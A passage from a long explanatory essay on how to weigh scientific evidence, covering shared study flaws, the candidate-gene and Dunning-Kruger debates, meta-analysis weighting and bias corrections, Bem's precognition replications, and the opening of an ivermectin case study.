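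A set of studies with some negative results can therefore be stronger evidence than one with only positive results. If the flaw always produces a positive result, a single negative result proves that it is absent. Real flaws rarely have such a consistent effect, so the last column of this table assumes a flaw that gives each study a 95 percent chance of a positive result.

| Positive results out of ten | Likelihood ratio, independent studies | Likelihood ratio, 10 percent chance of a shared flaw |
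|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 trillion | 2.6 |
| 9 | 14 billion | 8.7 |
| 8 | 190 million | 37 |
| 7 | 2.5 million | 170 |
| 6 | 33,000 | 800 |
| 5 | 430 | 390 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

If the studies are independent, each one that fails to support the claim weakens the case for it. If the studies may share a flaw, the first few failures strengthen the case, because flawed studies would seldom fail, while sound studies of a true claim would fail about two times in ten. After the fourth failure, further failures weaken the case.

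Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in police line-ups. They used an experiment in which witnesses picked out the culprit 52 percent of the time, and estimated that witnesses would pick an innocent suspect 13 percent of the time. They then supposed that 1 percent of line-ups are so badly run that 90 percent of witnesses choose the suspect, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, the probability of guilt then never reaches 95 percent, however many witnesses unanimously pick the suspect. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten witnesses who agree are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues compare this to a rule in the Talmud that a court had to acquit a defendant if it unanimously found him guilty.

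A reply on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, which borrows the title *Too good to be true*, describes these conclusions as mostly reasonable but a bit exaggerated, and suggests that they depend on an assumption of independence. The result certainly depends on what the flaw does. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that if a flawed test can still distinguish slightly between the two possibilities, enough results will eventually restore confidence. In the ten-study example, unanimity stops adding much support for the claim but never counts against it.

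### The critic's choice of paper

Suppose a critic shows that one of thirty related papers has a fatal flaw specific to that paper. The right conclusion about the other twenty-nine depends on how the critic chose that paper.

A paper picked at random is a fair but small sample of the papers behind a claim. If it is bad, a reader who had thought every proportion of bad papers equally likely should now expect about two thirds of the rest to be bad too. If the critic picked five at random and all five were bad, the expected share would rise to six in seven. Most readers will start out more optimistic than that, but they should still expect more bad papers than they did before.

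If defenders of a claim have named their best study and a critic shows that it cannot support the claim, the weaker studies probably can't either. This holds only if the study was best in the respect the critic attacked. For example, the paper with the most participants may have a worse memory test than a paper with forty.

A flaw in the weakest paper is little evidence against the others unless they share it. If each paper has a one in ten chance of being bad, a literature of thirty papers has a 96 percent chance of containing at least one bad paper, and a critic who goes looking will probably find it.

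Critics usually choose the best-known study, which may well not be the strongest. It is often the first, and first studies tend to overestimate effects, so a flaw in it is weaker evidence against the other papers than a flaw in the best one would be. The flaw matters more if later teams copied the study's method, as they often do.

Defenders of a claim have more right to pick the best paper than critics have to pick the weakest, since a claim needs some good evidence and bad papers do not cancel it out. But defenders have to choose by the quality of the design, because picking the paper with the most favourable result is as selective as picking the weakest one.

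### The serotonin transporter gene

The gene in the 2003 paper by Caspi and colleagues carries instructions for the serotonin transporter, a protein that many antidepressants act on. A stretch of DNA next to it, called 5-HTTLPR, comes in a short and a long version. Early studies that linked 5-HTTLPR directly to depression looked promising, but attempts to repeat them had mixed results. Caspi and colleagues explained this by proposing that the short version matters mainly for people who have been through stressful events. By July 2018, other authors had cited their paper more than 8,000 times.

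Hundreds of papers followed on this gene and on other candidate genes, which researchers pick because of what they seem to do in the body. A review of 103 studies from 2000 to 2009 on interactions between candidate genes and the environment found that 65 percent reported positive results. The median study had 345 participants.

In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues published a much larger test. They identified 18 genes that researchers had studied in connection with depression at least ten times, and preregistered their main analyses. Their samples ranged from 62,138 to 443,264 people and totaled 621,214. The largest sample had no data on 5-HTTLPR or on stress, so they tested Caspi's idea on volunteers from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Most of those analyses included about 115,000 people.

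Border and colleagues tried several definitions of depression and several kinds of adversity, and they set a lenient threshold for significance. No interaction between a gene variant and adversity passed it. Childhood trauma multiplied the odds of depression by 1.66, and the 5-HTTLPR variant changed that effect by a factor of 0.99, which is indistinguishable from no change. One variant of a different gene showed a tiny direct effect on current symptoms. As a group, the 18 genes were no more associated with depression than other genes.

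Supporters of the candidate genes had argued that very large studies measure depression too crudely to find such effects. Border and colleagues tested this by simulation. Even with half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma reports replaced by coin tosses, they would almost certainly have detected an effect that a study of 1,000 people had an even chance of finding. Their strong result for childhood trauma also shows that their measures worked. A much smaller genetic effect remains possible, but a study of 345 people could not have reliably found it.

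These studies rested on the premise that a single common variant could affect depression enough to show up in a few hundred people. That premise failed without anyone needing to find a mistake in the 2003 paper. Geneticists have since scanned the whole genomes of about 480,000 people, and the strongest variant they found changed the odds of depression by only 4.4 percent. A study would need about 34,100 participants to detect an effect of that size with 80 percent power. If that is as large as these effects get, then for all 18 genes alike, most of the positive results in small studies were luck, helped along by selective analysis and publication bias.

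A mixed record doesn't guarantee that the effects are real either. The candidate-gene literature contained failures too. In the review of 103 studies, 96 percent of the new findings were significant, compared with 27 percent of the attempts to replicate earlier ones. The failed replications had larger samples than the successful ones. If the effects had been real, the larger studies should have succeeded more often.

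Researchers still publish on these genes. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review, covers studies of whether particular variants change how exercise affects depression. It describes many of the reported effects as biologically plausible, but a large, reproducible effect from any single common variant as statistically unlikely. The results of Border and colleagues do not cast doubt on the findings that trauma makes depression more likely and that depression is partly heritable, through many variants with very small effects.

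### The Dunning-Kruger graph

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning gave students tests of humour, grammar and logic and asked them how well they had done. They divided the students into four groups by score and plotted each group's actual and estimated results. On one logic test, students in the bottom quarter scored around the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 68th. Kruger and Dunning argued that people need the same skills to do a task well and to judge their own performance, so poor performers can't see their mistakes. The popular version of this claim is that stupid people lack the intelligence to realise they are stupid.

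Critics say that the graph would look much the same without any such lack of insight. Suppose a student with a true ability of 60 expects to score 60, has an unlucky day and scores 50. The student now looks both less skilled and overconfident, though the only thing that went wrong was luck. A lucky student looks skilled and modest. Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, set out the problem in algebra. A score is skill plus luck, and overestimation is overconfidence minus that same luck. When researchers plot overestimation against score, the slope they should expect is

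measured slope = true slope − (1 + true slope) × share of luck,

where the share of luck is the proportion of the variation in scores that comes from luck. If skill and overconfidence are unrelated, the true slope is zero, and if half of the variation is luck, the measured slope is −0.5. Each extra point on the test then seems to remove half a point of overestimation, although skill has nothing to do with it.

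The pattern is stronger when people in general judge their own ability poorly. Suppose everyone guesses that they are at the 60th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose true average is about the 12th, will overestimate themselves by about 48 points on average, and the top quarter will underestimate themselves by about 28. Low scorers are more wrong about themselves in this example, but only because the same guess is further from their scores. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) focuses on the ends of the scale, where, for example, someone with a score close to zero has almost no room to guess too low.

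These faults come from a shared method, and hundreds of studies have used some version of that graph. Repeating the method with more students or in another country does not remove the faults, so the useful studies are the ones designed to avoid them.

Feld and colleagues asked economics students in Maastricht to predict an exam grade four weeks in advance. They then used the students' average grades from the previous year as a second measure of skill, because luck in those courses should be unrelated to luck in the exam. Among the 67 students they analysed, the slope went from −0.77 to −0.60. The artefact had exaggerated the effect, but most of it remained.

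Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, tested the explanation as well as the pattern. They showed mathematically that sensible people who start out expecting to do fairly well will produce a similar graph, even if everyone is equally good at spotting their own mistakes. They compared this model with one in which low scorers are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In two replications with about 4,000 people each, the data favoured the second model for both grammar and logic.

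McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave 151 students and graduates 48 visual puzzles to measure their skill, then 90 more on which they rated their confidence after every answer. Using separate puzzles meant that the same luck could not affect both measures. Less skilled people still overestimated themselves more, with a correlation of −0.57 between skill and error when people ranked themselves against others. But low scorers were less confident than high scorers, and they used the information they had about their own answers equally well. McIntosh and colleagues estimated that the pattern came almost entirely from the low scores themselves, and that differences in insight had little influence and, if anything, weakened it.

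McIntosh and colleagues, like Jansen and colleagues, found that low scorers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The two groups disagree about whether this is why low scorers overrate themselves.

Dunning defended the original account in an interview in Nautilus' *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026), saying that correcting for regression to the mean "dampens the effect only a little". He also discussed a study, which he did not name, with a result like McIntosh's, in which high scorers were no better at judging their performance once researchers had statistically separated judging from performing. Dunning replied that nobody separates the two in real life, and that the high scorers did judge better before the separation, as he and Kruger had said in 1999. This is a reasonable answer to the finding that low scorers used their information equally well, but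 it does not address McIntosh's other finding, that poor insight did little to produce the overestimation.

The newest challenge reports the opposite pattern, with the most able people being the most overconfident. According to the University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head*, Chris Dawson and David de Meza found this by reanalysing large replication datasets with a method that allows for randomness in both scores and predictions. In *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, Dawson and de Meza (2026) argue that overconfidence evolved as a signal of ability, because the bad decisions it causes harm able people less.

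Feld's formula may explain why the corrected results differ so much. By that formula, the true slope is positive only if luck's share of the variation in scores is larger than the size of the measured slope. For the Maastricht students, luck would have had to account for more than 77 percent of the variation in exam grades, but the correction to −0.60 implies about 42 percent. Some tests are much noisier than an exam. An early critique of the effect used a difficult test on which people's scores correlated only 0.17 with their scores on a second version, which suggests that luck accounted for more than 80 percent of the variation. Dawson and de Meza used a more elaborate method, but any correction of this kind depends heavily on the assumed share of luck.

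The effect may also differ between subject areas. In 2020 Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski reported that people misjudged their own intelligence by about the same amount at every level of intelligence. Hiller (2023) disputes this finding in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* reports a mostly negative result. In *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge*, Dolan (2025) describes research in which people who knew little about politics generally admitted it.

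The critics are right about the 1999 graph, and their objection also applies to the many studies that copied it. The claim therefore rests on the smaller number of studies with better designs. Several of these find that low scorers overestimate themselves more than high scorers do on some tasks, but by less than the graph suggests. Researchers still dispute whether this is because low scorers can't recognise their own mistakes, and the evidence does not support the popular belief that incompetent people are more confident than experts.

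### Does varied evidence solve the problem?

If all the studies might share a flaw, researchers should approach the same question with methods whose weaknesses are unrelated. The epidemiologists Marcus Munafò and George Davey Smith argued for this approach, under the name triangulation, in *Nature* in 2018. They pointed out that repeating a study can repeat its bias.

To test the walking claim, one team could run the laboratory experiment, where noise in a corridor could distort the results. Another could study students whose timetable sends them on a long walk before some classes and not others, but differences between the classes could mislead that team. A third could ask people to record their walks and take a short memory test on their phones every day for a month, but the results could be misleading if people tend to walk on days when they already feel well. These three problems are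 unlikely to all produce the same false benefit.

The ten-study calculation shows how much using different methods can strengthen the evidence. Suppose again that all ten studies are positive, and that each method has an independent 10 percent chance of a flaw that makes every study using it positive. If the studies are divided evenly among the methods, the likelihood ratio is about 2 with one method, 16 with two, 13,000 with five, and 33 million with ten.

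The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann describe an exception in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their model, an instrument is either reliable, and always right, or faulty, and gives answers at random. Suppose an instrument has a 20 percent chance of being reliable, and a faulty one gives a positive reading 20 percent of the time. Two positive readings from the same instrument then have a likelihood ratio of 7.25, while one positive reading from each of two such instruments has a combined ratio of about 5.1. A faulty instrument would rarely give two positives in a row, so the repeated reading suggests that the instrument is reliable. If the instruments were 80 percent likely to be reliable, positive readings from two different ones would be stronger evidence, with a ratio of 441, compared with 101 for two from the same instrument.

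The exception requires a faulty instrument to make a new, independent error each time. A noisy corridor instead gives the walkers the same unfair advantage in every session. If a faulty instrument always gives a positive reading, a second reading from it adds nothing, and a different instrument is always the better choice. Bovens and Hartmann's result is therefore a good reason to repeat a doubtful measurement when the worry is random error, but little reason to do so when the worry is bias.

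Triangulation has practical limits too. Different methods often measure slightly different things, so when their results disagree, it can be hard to tell whether one method is biased or both are accurate but measure different things. When the results agree, they may agree only that walking helps, with effects too different in size to be the same phenomenon. After seeing the results, researchers can also pick the methods that agree.

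Methods that look different may still share a flaw. Even a 1 percent chance of a flaw that would make all ten studies positive reduces the ratio from 33 million to about 15. Publication bias can do this, because journals can favour positive results whatever method produced them. A false premise can have the same effect. The candidate-gene researchers studied different genes, different kinds of stress, and outcomes ranging from diagnoses of depression to biological traits associated with it, but nearly all of them were looking for large effects in small samples.

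## What does a meta-analysis add, and what can it not repair?

The ten-study calculations treated each study only as positive or negative, but a meta-analysis also uses the size of each effect. Pooling the studies reduces random error, because chance overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out. It does not correct errors that push the results in the same direction, such as publication bias.

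### Pooling five studies

The table shows five invented studies of walking and memory. The standard error is roughly how much a study's estimate typically differs from the true effect by chance, and it shrinks as the number of participants grows. The last two columns give each study's share of the total weight under the two models explained below.

| Study | Participants (roughly) | d | Standard error | Fixed-effect share | Random-effects share |
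|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 3.6% | 11.0% |
| B | 65 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 5.2% | 13.9% |
| C | 100 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 8.1% | 17.7% |
| D | 400 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 32.4% | 27.7% |
| E | 625 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 50.7% | 29.7% |

The plain average of the five effects is 0.43, but it gives the 45 people in study A as much say as the 625 in study E. The simplest kind of meta-analysis, the fixed-effect model, weights each study by its precision:

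weight = 1 / (standard error)²

pooled effect = sum of (weight × d) / sum of weights

Here the pooled effect is 58.8 / 308.4, or 0.19. Its standard error is 1 / √308.4, or 0.057, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.30.

This model assumes that there is one true effect and that the five results differ only by chance. To check this, statisticians take the gap between each result and the pooled effect, square it, multiply it by the study's weight, and add up the five answers. If only chance were at work, the total, known as Q, would be about 4, one less than the number of studies. Here it is 12.3. I-squared is the share of Q that exceeds what chance would produce:

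I² = (Q − 4) / Q = 8.3 / 12.3 = 67 percent

So about two thirds of the variation in the results seems to come from something other than chance. I-squared is a proportion, however, and does not tell us how far apart the true effects are. For that we need the between-study variance, written τ² (tau squared). A widely used formula is:

τ² = (Q − 4) / (sum of weights − sum of squared weights / sum of weights) = 8.3 / 193.5 = 0.043

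The square root of this, 0.21, is the estimated standard deviation of the true effects. The random-effects model adds τ² to each study's own variance before working out the weights:

weight = 1 / ((standard error)² + τ²)

Study A now has a weight of 7.5 and study E a weight of 20.3, so study E counts 2.7 times as much as study A, down from 14 times. The pooled effect rises to 0.33, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.57.

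Spreading the weight more evenly makes sense if walking really helps more in some places than in others. Study E measured the effect very precisely, but in only one place, so an estimate of the average over many places should give weight to the other four studies as well.

When small studies find larger effects because of bias, the bias also increases their weight, because it makes the studies disagree and so raises τ². In this example, the combined weight of the three smallest studies rises from 17 percent to 43 percent. Studies D and E alone would give a pooled effect of 0.11.

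Other weighting schemes avoid this. One keeps the fixed-effect weights, which would leave the estimate here at 0.19, and widens the confidence interval when the studies disagree. Another weights studies by their number of participants. *Reducing the biases of the conventional meta analysis of correlations* reports that versions of both were less biased than random effects when pooling correlations, with or without publication bias.

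### How the average becomes inflated

Suppose walking has a true effect of d = 0.10 everywhere, and journals publish only significant benefits. A study with a standard error of 0.30 is then published only if its estimate is at least 0.59. About 5 percent of such studies reach that threshold, and their estimates average 0.71. For studies with a standard error of 0.08, the threshold is only 0.16. About 24 percent reach it, and their estimates average 0.20. Because of this selection effect, called the winner's curse, the average published estimate is about twice the true effect for the large studies and seven times the true effect for the small ones. Adding more studies selected this way would narrow the confidence interval, but the combined estimate would still be too high.

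Selective analysis is harder to study, because nobody can normally see the results that researchers chose not to report. Olsson-Collentine, van Aert and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analyzing the multiverse*, worked around this by using the raw data from ten multi-lab replications in psychology, where every laboratory had followed a fixed plan. They listed choices that a researcher without a plan might have made, such as which ages to include, how to handle outliers and how to combine questionnaire items into a score. They then reran the analysis with every combination of these choices, which typically gave thousands of possible results for each laboratory.

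In 70 percent of the 294 studies, no combination of choices produced a significant effect in the predicted direction. This suggests that turning a null result into a significant one is harder than many people think, which is reassuring about single studies. The results for meta-analyses are more worrying. When Olsson-Collentine and colleagues pooled the most favourable result from each laboratory, the average effect rose by 0.10 to 0.48 standard deviations, in the worst case from −0.03 to 0.45. Less thorough searches inflated the averages by similar amounts.

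A small bias in each study is enough to shift the pooled average if all the biases go in the same direction. When the team picked results at random, the differences cancelled out and the pooled averages hardly moved. Larger samples did not noticeably reduce the room for choice. Real literatures should be less distorted to the extent that some researchers report their results without picking among them, but the team also left out some common tricks, such as switching to a different outcome measure.

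### Estimating what is missing

A meta-analyst can't see unpublished studies, but their absence can leave a pattern. A funnel plot shows each study's effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, with the most precise studies at the top. Without bias, the results should spread out evenly on both sides of the pooled effect towards the bottom. If journals rejected small studies with weak results, one of the bottom corners will be empty. In the five-study example, the effects rise steadily from 0.05 to 0.80 as the standard errors grow, and no small study found a small effect. An old correction called trim and fill adds imaginary studies to the empty corner until the plot looks symmetrical, then recalculates the pooled effect.

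This pattern can also have an innocent cause. Long walks are hard to organise for 600 people, so perhaps the small studies used longer walks, which helped more. A correction based on the funnel plot would then remove part of a real effect.

PET-PEESE fits a line through the funnel plot and extends it to a standard error of zero, which represents an infinitely large study. PET relates the effect to the standard error, and PEESE relates it to the square of the standard error. For the five studies, the lines are:

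PET: d = −0.19 + 3.33 × standard error

PEESE: d = 0.04 + 9.36 × (standard error)²

The first number in each line is the corrected estimate. PET is the better description when there is no true effect and PEESE when there is one, so analysts normally use PET as a test to decide which to report. Counting the earlier pooled effects, the same five studies have now yielded 0.33, 0.19, 0.04 and −0.19. The last would mean that walking harms memory, which none of the five found. Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Bayesian meta‐analysis*, warn that PET-PEESE is especially unreliable with ten studies or fewer, so it isn't really suitable for five.

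Selection models use p-values instead. They estimate both the average effect and how much less likely journals were to publish a non-significant result than a significant one. If non-significant results were a fifth as likely to be published, each published one represents roughly five that researchers obtained. Two related methods, p-curve and p-uniform, use only significant results and estimate the true effect that would best explain their p-values. When there is no effect, significant p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, whereas a real effect produces many very small ones.

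Bartoš and colleagues developed robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA) because there were so many methods to choose from. It fits 36 models to the data, covering every combination of an effect or none, real differences between studies or none, and nine options for publication bias (none, six selection models, PET and PEESE). It starts by treating an effect and no effect as equally probable, then averages the models, giving more weight to those that predict the data well. RoBMA also produces a Bayes factor, which is how many times better the models with an effect predicted the data than the models without one. *Robust Bayesian multilevel meta-analysis* later extended the method to handle papers that contribute several results from the same people, which ordinary pooling would count as independent evidence.

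### When the corrections disagree

Carter, Schönbrodt and colleagues (2019), in *Correcting for Bias in Psychology*, tested the methods that existed before RoBMA on simulated literatures whose true effect they had set. They varied the amount of publication bias, selective analysis and heterogeneity, and took their sample sizes from real psychology research. According to R-bloggers' *Correcting bias in meta-analyses*, a summary by one of the team, both ordinary random-effects meta-analysis and trim and fill wrongly found an effect almost every time when there was publication bias and no true effect. Without publication bias, ordinary random-effects meta-analysis performed better than all the corrections, even with some selective analysis.

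No method did best under all conditions, so Carter and colleagues advised meta-analysts to report results from several and to say how their conclusions depend on which conditions are most plausible. They tried this on 116 real studies of willpower (ego depletion), and the estimates ranged from −0.27 to 0.55.

In *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses*, a post on his blog Replication Index, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack argues that this range is less contradictory than it looks because the methods average over different studies. PET-PEESE estimates the average effect in all the studies, but p-curve and p-uniform estimate it only in those with significant results, where the true effects will tend to be larger if effects vary. This difference explains a good part of the spread, but a reader who wants to know whether willpower runs out still has to decide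 which average answers that question. Schimmack also objects that Carter and colleagues favoured PET-PEESE because of how it performed in simulations, when they could have checked its assumptions against the ego-depletion data.

Selective analysis is a problem for all of these methods because they are designed to account for missing studies, whereas selective analysis leaves the study in place and changes its result. When Olsson-Collentine and colleagues applied three corrections to their deliberately distorted results, the estimates did not improve. In Schimmack's simulations, reported in Replication Index's *Beyond Carter et al. (2019)* (2025), selective analysis made the corrected estimates from every method too low by 0.1 to 0.2. A correction can therefore fail to remove inflation or remove too much, and readers may not be able to tell which has happened from the published results.

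### How much inflation is there?

The largest survey, *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses* (Bartoš, Maier and colleagues, 2022), applied Bayesian corrections to more than 68,000 meta-analyses from four fields. Each correction started from even odds that there was an effect.

| Field | Meta-analyses | Median probability of an effect, uncorrected | Corrected | Average overestimate of effect |
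|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 67,386 | 38.0% | 29.7% | 1.62 times |
| Environmental sciences | 199 | 99.8% | 70.7% | 1.78 times |
| Psychology | 605 | 98.9% | 55.7% | 1.39 times |
| Economics | 327 | 99.9% | 29.7% | 2.16 times |

In the typical economics meta-analysis, the probability that an effect exists fell from near certainty to less than one half. The probability changed least in medicine. Bartoš and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including the registration of clinical trials and the many medical outcomes, such as side effects, that nobody hopes to find.

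In psychology, estimates of how much meta-analyses inflate effects depend heavily on the correction method. Sladekova, Webb and Field collected several hundred psychology meta-analyses, chose bias corrections based on the simulations of Carter and colleagues, and found very little inflation on average. Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects*, reanalysed 406 of those estimates with RoBMA. The median correlation fell from 0.17 to 0.07, and the median probability of an effect fell from 0.97 to 0.53. They describe the earlier approach as a Catch-22, because choosing the right correction requires knowing how much bias there is, and finding that out requires a correction.

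Most of the meta-analyses that lost support became inconclusive. The undecided share rose from 17.2 to 39.2 percent, while the share with at least moderate evidence against an effect rose only from 18.5 to 23.9 percent. The correction hardly changed the probability of an effect for about four in ten meta-analyses.

The fall from 0.17 to 0.07 also overstates the role of publication bias. Bartoš and colleagues ran their Bayesian average with and without the bias corrections, and the corrections typically reduced the estimate by only 0.03. Much of the rest of the fall comes from the averaging itself, which pulls estimates toward zero.

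Schimmack thinks this pull toward zero is a serious fault. In Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, he explains that it happens twice. The models with an effect already assume that small effects are more likely than large ones, and RoBMA then averages their estimate with models that fix the effect at exactly zero. He simulated literatures in which true effects varied widely around an average of 0.20 and only studies with positive estimates were published. RoBMA's average estimate was 0.065. It gave at least moderate evidence that the average effect was zero in 31 of 100 runs, and at least moderate evidence for an effect in only 6.

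This is a harsh test, because no negative result gets published, however large the study. RoBMA's estimate was still closer to the truth than the uncorrected average of the published results, which was about 0.44. But those 31 runs are a problem, because someone who reads "evidence for no effect" in a journal will not take it to mean that the estimate is a bit low.

Bartoš and colleagues had answered part of this in their 2023 paper, before Schimmack's post. They conceded that RoBMA can underestimate effects when there is a lot of selective analysis, but they had also tested it on 28 sets of results from Many Labs 2, a multi-lab project with no publication bias, and it did not notably lower the estimates. When they repeated the psychology analysis with a starting assumption centred on an effect of 0.35, the inflation was smaller but still considerable. These checks suggest that RoBMA does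 not notably lower estimates when the data are unbiased, but they don't show what it does when all the negative results are missing.

Schimmack recommends looking at the models separately. In his simulation, the selection models alone gave about 0.06, and PET and PEESE alone gave 0.42. A single average of 0.065 does not show that disagreement, which may be the most useful thing a reader could learn from real data.

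### Precognition

In 2011 Daryl Bem, the psychologist who had advised researchers to go fishing in their data, published nine experiments in a leading journal as evidence of precognition, the ability to sense future events. His claim is a useful test of meta-analysis because nearly all scientists think precognition is impossible, so a method that finds it has probably gone wrong.

In Bem's first experiment, people guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture. The computer chose the side at random after they had guessed, so they should have been right half the time. They were right in 53.1 percent of the 1,560 trials with erotic pictures but did no better than chance with other pictures.

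Bartoš and colleagues used the nine experiments to demonstrate RoBMA, adding different corrections in turn.

| Corrections included | Estimated d | Bayes factor for precognition |
|---|---|---|
| Two selection models that ignore the direction of the effect | 0.149 | 98 |
| Those two, plus four that allow for a preference for positive effects | 0.097 | 1.9 |
| PET and PEESE only | 0.013 | 0.23 |
| All of the above | 0.038 | 0.48 |

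The same nine experiments yield Bayes factors of 98 and 0.23, which by the usual conventions are strong evidence for precognition and moderate evidence against it. Bartoš and colleagues call the later versions of the method an improvement, partly because their results agree better with what scientists believe about precognition. That is a fair way to check a method, but meta-analysts usually work on questions whose answers nobody knows, so they can't check their results this way.

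Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues (2016), in *Feeling the future*, then pooled 90 experiments from 33 laboratories in 14 countries and again found support for precognition. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed an earlier version in *The Control Group Is Out Of Control* (Slate Star Codex, 2014) and judged it far better than the average meta-analysis. The p-value was about one in eight billion and the Bayes factor was over seven billion. The funnel plot was symmetrical, the p-values were distributed as expected for a real effect, and by one standard formula it would have taken 559 unpublished null studies to explain the result away.

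Critics found problems in the studies that went into the meta-analysis. Alexander found that the list of exact replications included an experiment from 2004, seven years before the work it supposedly replicated, as well as Bem's own experiments. He could find only seven peer-reviewed exact replications, of which three had clearly positive effects, two had clearly negative ones and two were close to zero. Center for Open Science's *Bem is Back* (2014), a sceptical review, found no effect in the replications it treated as the proper set, and attributed the positive total to the other studies. According to Schwarzkopf's *We should have seen this coming* (2014), most replications by sceptical researchers had failed.

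Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, report a much stricter test, the Transparent Psi Project. They asked 29 experts, including Bem, to agree on a protocol for repeating his first experiment. Fifteen of the experts accepted Bem's interpretation and 14 did not. The team preregistered the analysis, sent the data to a public database as they came in, and had outside auditors check the work. Ten laboratories tested 2,115 people, who guessed correctly in 49.89 percent of 37,836 trials with erotic pictures. This result was 72 times as likely if people were guessing at random as if they could do better. If the true rate had been 51 percent, the study would have had a better than 95 percent chance of detecting it.

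Kekecs and colleagues ran only one study, but it included more than twice as many people as the 14 earlier studies of this design combined, which had given a pooled effect of 0.14. Adding Bem's original trials to the new ones gives a success rate of 50.0 percent. People did not score better when the experimenter believed in psychic powers, although few of the laboratory leaders held that belief.

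The newest replications also give reason for caution about preregistration. Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, ran three studies with 26,483 people using the same procedures. In the first, people did slightly worse than chance, at 49.48 percent. Nobody had predicted this, so the team designed a larger second study to test it and found it again, at 49.65 percent (p = 0.013). In the third study, which was even larger, the rate was 50.07 percent and the effect was gone. If the team had stopped after two studies, they would have had a confirmed effect in the wrong direction. Pooling the three by number of trials gives 49.87 percent, which is within the range expected by chance. The team considers a false positive more plausible than a psychic power.

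### A control group for science

Alexander used the 90-experiment meta-analysis to develop an idea he credits to Allan Crossman, that parapsychology is the control group for science. In a drug trial, doctors give some patients a placebo to see how many recover without the drug. It would be just as useful to know how often scientists find evidence for something that does not exist, but nobody could persuade a whole community of researchers to study an imaginary effect for decades. If psychic powers don't exist, parapsychologists have been doing this already. By Alexander's account, they get positive results about as easily as other scientists do. Positive results, even many of them pooled together, are therefore not enough to show that an effect is real.

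Besides publication bias, he points to badly run experiments, whose flaws large samples, low p-values and meta-analysis cannot correct. He describes a study by Marilyn Schlitz, who believed in psychic powers, and Richard Wiseman, who did not. They tested whether people's skin reacts when someone stares at them over a video link. They planned the experiment together and each ran half the sessions, in the same laboratory with the same equipment. Schlitz's sessions showed an effect and Wiseman's did not. Nobody knows why, and pooling their sessions would not have explained the difference.

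The argument also limits how far a huge Bayes factor should move anyone. The ten-study calculation shows that with even a 1 percent chance of a shared flaw, such experiments can favour psychic powers by at most 100 to 1, however many there are. Bem and his co-authors suggested that their Bayes factor should reduce one group of sceptics' odds against psychic powers from 10²⁰ to 10¹¹. Alexander replied that, by that reasoning, another 90 experiments of the same kind would presumably do the same again, until the sceptics had to believe.

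Parapsychologists can reply that this assumes what it needs to prove, because parapsychology is a control group only if psychic powers don't exist. Rabeyron, who co-wrote the 90-experiment meta-analysis, instead says in *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False* (2020) that the results lead to a paradox, which raises doubts about whether the scientific method is suited to studying psychic powers. He thinks mainstream psychology may have a related problem. This concedes much to Alexander, since on either view the usual methods cannot be trusted to settle the question.

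Another objection is that parapsychology is a poor control group for fields that regularly find large effects, because Bem's pooled effect was tiny. Some of the effect in those fields might remain after subtracting what parapsychologists can get from nothing. Alexander accepts part of this, and says that bad technique would rarely produce large effects consistently. But in work by Olsson-Collentine and colleagues, selective reporting alone moved one pooled average by nearly half a standard deviation, which gives some reason to doubt him.

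Kekecs and colleagues tested the argument with an experiment. If the positive findings in parapsychology come entirely from bias and error, which they call the pure bias theory, Bem's effect should vanish once researchers control for both, and in their experiment it did. Bem and other believers had approved the protocol beforehand, so they would find it hard to complain that sceptics had changed the rules to keep them out. The test covered only one type of experiment, though, and it could not identify which biases had produced the earlier results. Researchers in other fields may be more or less careful than parapsychologists, and they would have to run a similar test to find out how much of their own evidence comes from bias.

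## Can one bad study overturn a whole meta-analysis?

One bad study can overturn a meta-analysis if it carries enough weight and its result differs enough from the others. More often, removing the bad study leaves a smaller or less certain effect. The best-known case is ivermectin, a cheap antiparasitic drug that many people took for COVID-19. The popular claim that it saved lives was based on a couple of dozen randomised trials, most of them small.

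### The early meta-analyses

Ivermectin stopped the virus from multiplying in laboratory dishes, but only at concentrations that normal doses don't produce in patients. Mac Sweeney reports in *The Last Drop*, an essay on a later ivermectin trial, that US pharmacies dispensed about 39,000 ivermectin prescriptions in the week ending 8 January 2021, up from about 3,600 per week before the pandemic.

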